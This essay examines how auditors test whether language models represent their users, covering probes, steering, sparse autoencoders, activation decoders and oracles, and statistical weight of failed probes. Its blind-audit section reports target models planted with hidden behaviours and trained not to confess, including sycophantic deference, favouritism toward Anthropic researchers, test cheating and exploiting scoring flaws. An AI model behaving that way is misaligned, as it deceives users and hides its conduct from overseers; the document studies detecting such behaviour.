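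In steering, the researcher chooses N, the strength of the push, so an answer may change under a strong push even if real users barely move the activations along w. The first step of the mediation analysis is meant to address this problem, but it relied on role-played conversations with unusually strong clues. A more direct test would take real conversations, subtract the shift that the user's own words caused, and check whether the answers changed. The direction w may also include correlated features, as Kumar and colleagues showed for probes in general, so a push toward "older adult" may partly be a push toward simpler language.

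Steering does little to help an auditor whose probe has failed. The weight vector of a probe with 52% accuracy is probably mostly noise. If adding that vector to the network's activations doesn't change the answers, the network may still be using information about the user's expertise that it encodes along another direction.

Chen and colleagues also tested their probes on real Reddit comments. Without further training, the probes predicted the writers' self-reported gender with 89.5% accuracy, so they had learned more than the quirks of role-played dialogue. They may still have relied on topics that men and women discuss at different rates. Training a word-count classifier on the same synthetic conversations and testing it on the same comments would show whether they did.

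### Stereotyped cues

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, avoided much of the word-count problem by training their probes on one kind of text and applying them to another. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them on three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each conversation begins with the user's introduction, which may state an identity, such as being 16 years old. In six further rounds, the user asks about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that are either neutral or stereotypical of some group.

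The researchers trained the probes only on the introductions, with an extra class for those that gave no information. The probes reached 100% accuracy and were then applied to later points in the conversations. A classifier based on word counts from the introductions would have learned nothing about miso soup, so if a probe's prediction changes after a user mentions it, the association must come from the network.

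After stereotypically Asian content from users who had not mentioned their race, the race probe on Gemma predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral content. The race probe on Llama predicted "Asian" in 24.6% of the stereotyped conversations and never after neutral content. The comparison with neutral conversations is essential because the probes also made predictions without any cue. On both models, the age probe drifted toward "child" as neutral conversations went on.

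Some inferences persisted even after users stated who they were. In Gemma, this was clearest for non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. The probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56.4% to 74.2% of these conversations and the stated group in 23.9% to 39.3%. Llama was more resistant to stereotypes, but after stereotypes of another gender appeared, the probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

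A weak result in the same study shows how a probe can miss information that the network still has. When users stated their age and then discussed neutral topics, the probe's accuracy on OLMo fell to 67% by the end of the conversation. Neplenbroek and colleagues also measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word. After "I think the age of this user is", the correct age group had the lowest surprisal in about 90% of conversations. The two measures are not strictly comparable, since the probe could also predict "no information". But OLMo's output still favoured the right group in many conversations where the probe did not predict it. The probe was trained on activations from the start of a conversation, and it may have worked less well on those from the end.

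The researchers also tried to correct the stereotyped inferences by steering. Steering toward the stated identity worked well. For every group, the stated group then had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations. For users who had not stated an identity, steering toward "no information" generally failed. When these users asked for recommendations or a story, the answers mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before steering. A developer who tried to switch off a user model this way could easily make its effects worse.

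Whether an effect appears can depend on the choice of cue. *What gives you away*, a LessWrong post, examined how adding a word about price changes a model's prediction of socioeconomic status. Luxury terms such as "five-star" changed the prediction in 6 of 10 pairs of prompts, but budget terms such as "cheapest" changed it in only 1 of 16, so an auditor who tested only budget terms would have seen almost no effect.

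### Real conversations

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between chat models and real people. They used the PRISM dataset, which has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. They also used 26,521 English conversations from the Community Alignment Dataset, with 1,220 participants in India and the United States. Most of the Community Alignment conversations began with a preset question. Participants in both datasets had reported their own demographic details.

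The researchers trained linear probes at the last token of every layer of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each attribute, they trained one probe to distinguish all the groups in their natural proportions and another to distinguish two groups cut to equal size. They scored the probes by macro F1. A group's F1 score combines the share of its members that the probe identifies with the share of the probe's predictions for that group that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores, so a group of 20 people counts as much as a group of 1,000.

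The best scores were about 0.4 for all groups and 0.7 for two balanced groups. Except for education in PRISM, the probes in some of the later layers beat both random guessing and always predicting the most common group. For two equal groups, a score of 0.7 corresponds to an accuracy of about 70%, which implies at least 0.12 bits of information about the user.

Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to infer demographics from a single conversation. This follows only if the conversations contain enough evidence for a better reader to succeed. One PRISM participant asked how to open a portal to another dimension and then whether the assistant understood quantum physics. No reader could reliably tell that person's marital status. Scores were highest for English proficiency, which shows in almost every sentence a person writes. One would expect this if the scores depended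 mainly on how much the text revealed.

The scores above the baselines are hard to interpret too, because neither baseline used the text. Topics differ between groups in PRISM. For example, more educated participants talked more about travel and managing relationships, and those who had finished only secondary school talked more about animals and pets. A probe that detected these topics would beat both baselines. A probe could also beat them by identifying individuals, since each participant in the Community Alignment Dataset contributed about 22 conversations on average. Putting all of a person's conversations in either the training set or the test set would prevent this.

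Topic also influenced the answers much more than demographics. The researchers added questions about salaries, benefits, and medical, legal and political matters to the real conversations, and compared the answers of Gemma, Llama and a third model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the largest gap averaged $342, but the gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000. A regression on topic, demographics and language features accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations, with topics the strongest predictors. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommendations, while those about tight budgets or job searches led to lower ones.

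The models could still have represented their users despite these results. A user who asks about budget travel reveals something about their finances, and a model that then recommends a lower salary may be using that information. The researchers did not probe for income, so a model could represent a user's finances even if the probes for every demographic label gave weak results.

### The same model on different data

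The studies cover different models, which limits how far their results can be combined:

| Study | Users | Models probed |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Role-played | Llama-2-Chat-13B |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2025 | Templates | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026 | Real people | Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B |

The Gemma models belong to different generations, so the strong stereotype effects in Gemma 2 are weak evidence about the education result in Gemma 3. The 2025 study also did not test education. Only Llama 3.1 8B appears in both of the later studies. In the 2025 study, when template users stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, probes recovered it with over 90% accuracy throughout the conversation. In the 2026 study, which used real people, the scores for age, gender and ethnicity were low. Because the network was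 the same, it was able to represent these attributes in a form that linear probes can read. The studies differed in their users and also in their probing method, since the 2026 study did not add a sentence about the user before taking the activations.

### Asking the model

Asking a chat model about its user requires no access to activations, but it can miss what a probe finds in the same model. After stereotyped conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues had the simulated users ask questions such as "What is my race?" For every model and group, at most 2% of the answers named the stereotyped group, even where the probe on Gemma predicted "Asian" 98.8% of the time. Indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival of their own culture, and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. The researchers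 had expected that safety training might make models refuse direct questions about demographics. An auditor who relied on such questions could mistake a refusal for evidence that the model had not inferred the attribute.

The 2026 study does not allow the same comparison because it did not probe Kimi K2.6, the only model it prompted. Neplenbroek and colleagues chose Kimi, a more powerful model, because Tonneau and colleagues had found that Llama 3.1 8B did badly at this task. Llama mostly answered "White" when asked for a user's race, unless the user had stated it. Kimi had to choose a group for each of seven attributes in PRISM. It beat always naming the most common group only for gender (58.6% against 49.8%) and English proficiency (70.4% against 58.9%). We can't tell from these figures whether Kimi's activations contained more information about users than its answers did.

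Open-ended questions can bring up attributes that nobody has trained a probe for. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their assumptions about users. On datasets that test whether models flatter people, the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". An auditor with probes only for age, gender and education would not have tested for that assumption. But a verbal answer, like a reading probe, may reflect an inference the model made only because someone asked.

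### Personas with several dimensions

*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) divides what a model represents about its user into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with subcategories. It finds that user personas occupy low-dimensional subspaces, each spanned by a few independent directions, rather than a single generic "user" direction. Positions along these directions predicted whether a model would refuse a particular prompt, and interventions along them changed the user profile the model inferred.

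A linear probe can read any direction in such a subspace if the auditor has labels for it, so this is not the kind of nonlinear code that defeats linear probes. But each probe covers only one direction and will miss a difference between users that lies only along the others. The same applies to Fuentes and Mueller's expertise direction.

### The education result in PRISM

The only clear null result in these studies came from the probe that had to distinguish all levels of education in PRISM. In the main text, Neplenbroek and colleagues report this result only for Gemma, but an appendix cites the charts for both Gemma and Llama. When they compared equal numbers of graduates who held a further degree and people who had at most finished secondary school, the probes for both models beat the baselines. Linear probes could therefore recover at least some information related to education from the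 same models on the same dataset.

The choice of metric may partly explain this result. PRISM records eight levels of education, so random guessing or always naming the most common level gives a macro F1 of at most about 0.125. The probe failed to beat these low baselines, but partial knowledge raises macro F1 only a little. A probe that perfectly separated the lower four levels from the upper four, then always named the most common level in each half, would score at most 0.25. A noisier version could easily score about the same as the baselines.

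The comparison that succeeded differed from the one that failed in three ways, because it had equal groups, fewer groups and a wider gap between them. Separate tests could show which of these mattered, and whether something else contributed:

| Possible explanation | Evidence so far | Test that would help to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal groups | The balanced comparison succeeded | Compare the same two levels in their natural proportions |
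| Levels too close together | The successful comparison left out the middle levels | Train a linear probe to predict the rank of the level, with equal weight for each |
| Too few people | 1,500 participants are spread over eight levels | Plot the score against the number of people in the training set |
| Text reveals little | Kimi was right in 33% of conversations, choosing among three levels | Train strong text classifiers on the same data to estimate the ceiling |
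| Wrong probe or token | The study used linear probes at the last token | Try nonlinear probes and probes that combine all tokens |
| Success came from topic | Topics differ with education | Measure what the activations add to a baseline of topic and word counts |
| The network does not distinguish the levels | No direct evidence | Repeat the probes on text from which other readers can identify the level |

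Kimi's 33% accuracy is no better than random guessing, but it isn't strong evidence that the text reveals little. Kimi often answered "middle", and a reader who placed everyone one level too low would score badly while still detecting real differences. A classifier trained on PRISM's own labels would correct for such a shift, so it would estimate the ceiling on accuracy better than a prompted model does.

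An auditor would most like to confirm the last explanation, but it would be plausible only if the others had been ruled out. That would require strong text classifiers to identify the eight levels well and varied probes with enough data to fail. Even that result would apply only to the distinction between eight levels, because the models' activations already separate the extremes.

Across these studies, only three weak results have a second measurement that helps identify the cause. OLMo's declining score for age came at least partly from the probe. Llama's low scores on real people probably came mainly from the data, though the change of method may have contributed. The education result came at least partly from the choice of groups and the way of scoring them. Nobody has traced a weak result to a network that lacked the information, but three cases are too few to estimate how often that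 happens. Each check also worked by finding the information in some other way, so it could show that a null result was false but never that the network lacked the information.

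## Attributes that nobody thought to test

A probe needs labels, and researchers have mostly used labels from survey forms, such as age, gender and education. But the claim that a network has no user model covers every attribute, and nothing in training favors representing users by survey categories.

Suppose a developer trained the mathematics assistant on users' ratings of its proofs. The assistant could earn higher ratings by tracking which users are impatient, since they prefer short answers, or which users accept unproved steps, since a gap doesn't lower the rating if the reader never queries it. It could also track a mixture that is high for users who write briefly, use standard notation and have not yet objected to anything. That mixture might predict ratings better than either of the others, but English has no word for it, so nobody would list it as an attribute to test. A weak correlation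 between expertise and any of these attributes would be enough to produce the auditor's 52%.

### Why a list cannot be exhaustive

Every two-way attribute divides the users into two groups. With n users, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign each person to group A or group B. Swapping the names of the groups leaves the division unchanged, which halves the number, and one of the remaining assignments puts everybody together. That leaves

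2^(n−1) − 1

ways to divide the users. Three users allow 3 divisions and ten users allow 511. With 300 users there are about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Testing many attributes covers few of the possible ways to divide users. If 80 uncorrelated attributes, each with two values, are tested on 1,500 users, together they account on average for only about 5% of the variation in a random split of those users into two equal groups.

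Most of these ways of dividing users are arbitrary, and representing them would not help a network. The number of possible divisions therefore does not make it likely that a network tracks an attribute outside the auditor's list. It does show that an auditor who relies on a list also needs a reason to think that training favours the attributes on it, and failed probes cannot provide one.

### Sparse autoencoders

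A sparse autoencoder proposes features without labels. Researchers train it to rewrite each activation pattern a as a sum of directions from a long dictionary:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m.

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1, and fᵢ, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature at the current token. The dictionary usually has many more entries than there are activations, but only a few are active at once. A common version minimises

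‖a − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises active features. A person or a language model then reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and gives it a name. An auditor who looked through these names could come across impatience without having thought of it beforehand.

The penalty causes the autoencoder to drop weak features. If an activation pattern contains a single direction with strength s, and the autoencoder represents it with strength f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf. This is lowest at f = s − λ/2 if s is greater than λ/2, and at f = 0 otherwise. Anything weaker than λ/2 therefore stays in the reconstruction error, however much it influences the network's output. Anthropic found that Claude's performance on some tasks depends on a set of patterns that are smaller in magnitude than its other representations.

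Barez and colleagues list known faults in the dictionary itself: features that never activate, duplicate features, single concepts split across several features, and contents that change when training starts from a different random seed. A feature for impatient users could therefore be missing from one dictionary and present in another.

Naming and filtering features removes more attributes from consideration. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an automated investigator features from a sparse autoencoder. The raw output was too long and noisy to use directly, so they discarded features that a language model judged to be low-level or syntactic, then discarded tokens whose active features shared no theme. These filters suit a search for a hidden topic, but a user's expertise may show in low-level features such as notation, and a mixture of brevity, notation and compliance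 would probably look like noise.

### Decoders that answer questions about activations

Another approach, LatentQA, trains a second language model, called the decoder, to answer questions about the activations of the first. The decoder receives a prompt made of placeholder tokens and a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Researchers insert the first model's activations at the placeholders and train the decoder on examples with known answers.

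Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce applied this method to user models in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. They chose 80 attributes, such as how often a person exercises, each with 3 to 20 possible values. A system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) gave one user's value for an attribute. The user then asked a question where that value mattered, such as how many calories to eat. The researchers kept an example only if the model's answer fitted the attribute. The decoder received activations only from the user's question, so it could not read the system prompt directly.

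The decoders for Llama 3.1 8B were trained on 74 attributes, with six others held back, including gender, age and marital status. They could still read attributes they had not seen in training. They did about as well as asking the model itself an open question, or better, in every comparison except one involving country, occupation and religion.

On the real conversations in PRISM, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly in 61% of cases, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama directly. They also asked Llama to write a hypothetical encyclopedia entry and an obituary for the user, and recorded the gender it assumed in both. The decoder matched this assumed gender in 73% of cases, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' true genders did.

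A probe can also miss a user model when the attributes a network assumes differ from the user's true attributes. Suppose the mathematics assistant treats everyone who writes tersely as an expert, but terse writing is equally common among experts and novices. A probe for true expertise will score 50%, even though every answer depends on how the assistant classifies its user. To detect this user model, the auditor needed to test for whether the assistant treats the user as an expert.

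Choi and colleagues also checked that the decoder read something Llama uses. They found small sets of neurons that influenced Llama's assumptions about a user's country, including 14 neurons for France and 8 for South Korea. When they changed these neurons' activity, the decoder's answers followed the change in Llama's behaviour fairly closely, although they had never trained the decoder on such interventions.

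The decoder reduces the need for labels, but the auditor still has to name the attribute. In the accuracy tests, the decoder chose from a list of values for an attribute the researchers had specified. The training data also favoured clear cases, since the first filter for the 8B model kept 78,964 of 399,232 examples. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the decoder would miss a faint user model. For a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, the decoder named the gender of PRISM users correctly in 47% of cases. That was higher than the 26% from an open question and the 6% from a multiple-choice one, but always naming the most common gender in PRISM would be right about half the time.

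### Activation oracles and planted secrets

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders for questions of any kind. Their roughly one million examples included questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification tasks, and the prediction of text before or after the place where they took the activations. They then tested these oracles on models that other training had given a known secret, so that each miss was visible:

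| Hidden information | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the model hints at but never states | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals |
| Facts about fictional people, open models | about 14% | about 5% for an untrained decoder |

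Another set of models answered as though every user had the same gender, but denied doing so. A decoder trained only on questions about system prompts identified the gender in 91% of cases with the best learning rate (which sets the size of each training step), but in only 65% with the second-best. An auditor using the second decoder would have missed more than a third of the cases for a reason unrelated to the models she was testing. These models' weights also encoded a fixed assumption about all users, which is different from registering something about the person typing.

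The oracle's misses on the fictional people are hard to interpret. When Karvonen and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models open questions, the models gave correct facts over 80% of the time. The oracle, however, received activations from a prompt that contained only a name. It may have missed information in those activations, or the model may retrieve a fact such as a person's favourite food from its weights only when asked about it. Karvonen and colleagues note that the models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, so the activations may not have held the facts robustly.

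The oracles also give many wrong answers, because they were never trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles gave answers too vague to check and confidently made things up when the researchers pressed for detail. It also describes text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs nearby text from the activations and answers from that. If an oracle recovers a technical term that the user misused and infers from it that the user is a novice, the network itself may never have made that inference.

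An oracle's failure can be just as misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a near-chance result on detecting sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The oracle was right 50% of the time because it answered "no" to almost everything. But if one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic case are picked at random, the oracle gives "yes" a higher score in the sycophantic case 83% of the time. The scores contained a strong signal, and the null result came from the cut-off between "yes" and "no".

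The oracle's performance also depends on how many tokens' activations it receives. When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activations and 2.10 with those of the last 50 tokens.

Bauer and colleagues can make positive answers more reliable by asking the same question ten times. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right in 46.6% of cases overall, but in 94.3% of those where at least eight of the ten answers agreed. Only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. The filter helps an auditor who wants to trust a discovery, but the auditor gets no answer for the other four-fifths of cases, which include most of the secrets.

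### Descriptions without a question

Some newer methods do not require the auditor to choose an attribute to test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One describes an activation pattern in words, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain whatever is most useful for that.

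The first model could mention an impatient user without any prompting, and the reconstruction error measures how much the description left out. But, as with a sparse autoencoder, training gives little reward for including the user if leaving them out barely increases the error. The description might also cover an unnamed mixture in a roundabout phrase that the auditor would not recognise as information about a person.

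In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) instead trained their system to predict the model's behaviour. An encoder reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions from that list alone. This training gives a faint feature with a large effect on behaviour a better chance of staying on the list. The system reported user attributes accurately, but, as with other decoders, someone has to ask about them first.

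In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic searched for everything a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how activations affect the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts, according to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). They call the resulting set of representations the J-space. An auditor could look there for user-related concepts without choosing them in advance.

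However, a user model might lie outside the J-space. According to Anthropic, the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, including fluent speech and correct grammar. When the researchers prevented Claude from using it, Claude still interacted normally but lost its more complex reasoning. Claude might also be able to adjust an explanation's vocabulary to its reader without the J-space. Finding no concept of the user there would therefore not show that the model's answers are independent of the user.

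### Blind audits

Blind audits measure how often investigators find a property that nobody has described to them. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Four teams and one model are too few for a reliable hit rate, and the exercise cannot be repeated with people who know the answer.

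Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, giving each one of 14 hidden behaviours in one of four ways, and trained the targets not to confess. The investigator examined each target 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

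With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to complete, raised the rate to 58.0%. On the hardest quarter of the targets, the average across all tools was 22.2%. Every target had a planted behaviour, so an auditor who treated a failed search as proof that there was none would have been wrong every time. The success rates also overstate how well an auditor would do without knowing the truth, because that auditor would still have to work out which of the ten guesses was correct.

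Two of the behaviours are especially relevant to user models. Some targets deferred to users who were wrong. Across 64 runs, the investigator found this behaviour 17 times with chat alone and 41 times when it could read summaries of longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Other targets gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this second behaviour by chatting, and no tool that read or changed activations helped.

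The choice of prompts probably explains much of that failure. The sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle both read activations from 50 fixed, general prompts. If nobody in those prompts claims to work at Anthropic, the activations contain no sign of such a user, so even a perfect method would not detect one.

A different tool, which made the target write the user's side of the conversation, found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on another. The target produced users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. This is a promising way to find user attributes that aren't on a list, since the model generates the candidates. But these targets had recently trained on material about such users, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than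 those that arise more diffusely. The tool's advantage also largely disappeared on the targets that were hardest to audit.

Finding evidence was also easier than interpreting it. For a target model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In the same way, an auditor could see a feature for short messages and never consider that it marks impatient users.

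### A probe for identity

One supervised test covers every fixed attribute without naming any of them. Let W be the identity of the user, one of n people, and let A be any attribute that stays the same for each person. Since W determines A, the data-processing inequality gives

I(A;R) ≤ I(W;R).

If the activations R contain no information about which of n people is typing, they contain none about any fixed attribute of those people, including combinations of attributes that have no name. This covers all 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to divide them into two groups.

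The auditor could ask 100 people to work on the same exercises and explain in their own words where they got stuck. She would train a probe on some of the exercises to identify who was writing and test it on the others, so that it could not succeed by recognising who had chosen which topic.

The test also works for linear probes. Suppose that a linear probe gives a user probability p(a|r) of belonging to group a, which has n_a members. An identity probe can divide this probability equally among them:

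q(w|r) = p(a|r) / n_a.

This identity probe is also linear, in the sense that it computes one weighted sum per person and applies a softmax. It gains exactly as many bits about identity as the original probe gained about the group. The best linear identity probe therefore gains at least as many bits as the best linear probe for any fixed attribute. If the auditor could show that no linear probe distinguishes the 100 people, she would also have shown that no linear probe can read any of their fixed attributes.

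A failed probe does not show that a network lacks a model of its user. Any probe's score gives only a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the user's attributes. We would need an upper bound to limit how much the activations could contain about an attribute nobody tested.

The identity probe is also harder to train and less sensitive than a probe for a single attribute. With 5,120 activations and 100 people, it must learn about 512,000 weights, a hundred times as many as a two-way probe. If the activations revealed one evenly split attribute with 70% accuracy and nothing else, a probe for that attribute would easily succeed on 1,000 test conversations. The identity probe could at best pick the right group 70% of the time and then guess among its 50 members, for an accuracy of 1.4%, compared with 1% by guessing among all 100 people. With 1,000 conversations, chance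 alone moves that figure by about 0.6 points either way, so the result would look null.

The test covers only the people who take part. If one person in 1,000 has some trait, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of including nobody with it.

In practice the probe would more often succeed, because people have habits of spelling, punctuation and greeting that even an untrained network's activations preserve. The auditor would then have to measure how much better the activations predict the attribute than word and character counts alone.

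An identity probe does not detect a user's passing states. Suppose that each of the 100 people is impatient in half of their conversations, and that the activations encode impatience perfectly and nothing else about the user. Knowing whether a user is impatient then doesn't help identify them, so even an ideal identity probe would stay at 1% accuracy, although the activations contain a full bit of information about the user's mood. The same applies to whether a user agrees with the assistant's last claim, and to users' emotions and intentions, which *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* finds that models represent.

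The auditor could catch some of these states by giving each session its own label, then training the probe on some of the session's messages and testing it on others. The label determines any state that lasts the whole session. But she would have more labels with fewer examples of each, and she would still miss states that change within a session, such as frustration that builds up after a bad hint. If she gave every prompt its own label, the test would cover every user state that the prompts reveal. But by the injectivity theorem, almost any transformer would contain the information needed to tell the prompts apart, whether or not it had a user model.

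## How much a failed probe should count

A failed probe can be evidence that a network lacks a model of its user, but it cannot prove this. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the same probe would fail on networks that do have a user model, and an auditor can try to measure that rate.

### Two defences of failed probes

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees that one failed probe is poor evidence of absence. Yetman compares probing to a scavenger hunt in which a small probe is like a child and the rest of the network is like an adult. If the child can follow the clues, the adult surely can too, but the adult may also succeed where the child gets stuck. Yetman therefore recommends trying many probes, including the best small one from each family. If they all fail, their failure is "strong (though defeasible) evidence" that the activations contain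 no information about the attribute.

A probe can succeed without detecting the attribute itself. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann's probes separated true statements from false ones but did much worse on negated versions of the same statements. The probes had apparently learned something that only correlated with truth. This possibility makes a probe's success harder to interpret and its failure more informative. For example, a probe for expertise could succeed by detecting confidence or technical vocabulary, so its failure is also some evidence that the network doesn't represent those.

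Yetman's conclusion is too strong if "information" means mutual information, as it does in that paper. The injectivity theorem implies that a transformer's activations almost surely contain whatever the text reveals about the user. The argument is more plausible if its conclusion is only about what probes of the kinds that failed could extract.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, defend negative results for a different reason. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They did the same with sentences whose subjects were all singular, and again with sentences whose objects were all singular. They then probed each network for the property that had been constant in its training.

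The probes were right in 72% to 83% of cases, against 50% for guessing. These scores were within three percentage points of those for networks trained on the same number of sentences in which the property did vary. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 71%, but whether the property had varied in training still made little difference.

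The automatic labels used to sort the sentences matched the standard ones only 88% to 89% of the time. An artificial task avoided this problem. The network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task.

Networks therefore encode many properties that they do not need, so a successful probe is weak evidence of what a network uses. Ravichander and colleagues add that a negative result "can be more meaningful than a positive one." The reasoning is that a network cannot use information that its activations lack.

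Suppose that a probe succeeds on 99% of networks that use a property and on 90% of networks that do not. A success multiplies the odds that a network uses the property by 0.99/0.90, or about 1.1. A failure multiplies the odds that it does not by 0.10/0.01, or 10. But if the probe succeeds on only 91% of the networks that use the property, a failure multiplies those odds by just 0.10/0.09, or about 1.1. A failure is therefore strong evidence that a network does not use the property only when the probe rarely misses networks that do.

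### The weight of a null result

The same calculation works for the claim that a network has no user model. The *power* of a probe is the probability that it detects a user model when there is one. Its false-positive rate is the probability that it appears to detect one when there is none. By Bayes' rule, a null result multiplies the odds of absence by

(1 − false-positive rate) / (1 − power).

To estimate a probe's power, an auditor needs positive controls, which are networks known to contain a user model. Suppose she plants a user model in 40 copies of the mathematics assistant, and her probe finds 30 of them, with a false-positive rate of 5%. A failed probe is then 0.95/0.25, or 3.8, times as likely if the assistant has no user model as it is if the assistant has one. If she was initially 10% confident that the assistant has no user model, a failed probe raises the odds of absence from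 1:9 to 3.8:9, or a probability of about 30%.

If she finds all 40, her estimate of the miss rate is zero and the ratio is infinite, but 40 successes are too few to justify that. A method that misses 7.2% of user models would still find all 40 with probability 0.928⁴⁰, or 5%, so the miss rate is at most 7.2% with 95% confidence. The table also applies this cautious bound to other cases.

| Planted user models found | Miss rate | Ratio | Credence in absence, from 10% |
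|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 | 25% (estimate) | 3.8 | 30% |
| 30 of 40 | 38.7% (upper bound) | 2.5 | 21% |
| 40 of 40 | 7.2% (upper bound) | 13 | 59% |
| 254 of 254 | 1.17% (upper bound) | 81 | 90% |

The starting credence of 10% is only an example, but a low figure is reasonable for a chat model. Probes have found user attributes in many such models, and Ravichander and colleagues found that networks encode properties even when their training task doesn't require them.

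Lowering the false-positive rate can't raise the ratio much, because the numerator is at most 1, and it can even weaken a null result. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if its accuracy is significantly higher than that of probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points on average. This is a sensible precaution for someone claiming that a network represents grammar.

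Suppose, however, that the assistant has a user model from which the auditor's probe can predict expertise with 54% accuracy, and that she tests the probe on 1,000 conversations. If she counts any accuracy above 52.6% as a success, her false-positive rate is 5%, her power is 81%, and a null result is 5 times as likely without such a model as with one. If she requires 55%, false positives almost disappear, but her power drops to 26% and a null result is only 1.4 times as likely without the model.

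Checking only for false positives can also hide a loss of power. *Excess Separability* (2026) tests activations for signs that a model has seen benchmark questions before. Its baseline depends on which surface feature of the questions the analyst chooses. With a poorer choice, power fell from 82.5% to 45%, while the false-positive rate stayed at or below 5%. The study calls this failure benign because the method misses real cases rather than reporting false ones, but missed cases are the dangerous error for an auditor claiming absence. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the weight of a null result would fall from 5.4 to 1.7, and the false-positive checks would not reveal the drop.

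*Excess Separability* also measures how power depends on the strength of a planted effect. In two simulations, power was 78% and 86% at a strength of about 1.5 on the study's scale, and it reached 100% at a strength of 3. The method was unreliable below a strength of about 1, so the study recommends reporting a detection floor with every null result. Similarly, an auditor who finds 40 strong user models learns little about her power to detect a faint one.

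Shuffled labels do not measure every kind of false positive. A network without a user model may still preserve the words that experts use, and a probe can succeed by counting them. If probes succeeded this way in 60% of networks without a user model, the ratio for a probe with 75% power would be only 0.40/0.25, or 1.6. The auditor can reduce such errors by testing whether the activations add anything to a word-count baseline. She then has to measure the power of this new test, which may miss user models that the old one found.

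### When every probe fails

Yetman's claim concerns a set of failed probes, and the weight of that evidence depends on whether the probes tend to fail together. Suppose an auditor tries ten probes, each with 50% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, if the network has no user model and 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%, if it has one. The ratio of these probabilities is about 610, which would raise a 10% credence that the network lacks a user model to almost 99%. If the ten probes always succeed or fail together, they count as a single probe with a ratio of 1.9, and the credence rises only to 17%.

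The failures of linear probes on neighbouring layers are probably far from independent, since an exclusive-or encoding can defeat all the probes at once. The auditor can check this by running the complete set on her positive controls and counting a user model as found if any probe detects it.

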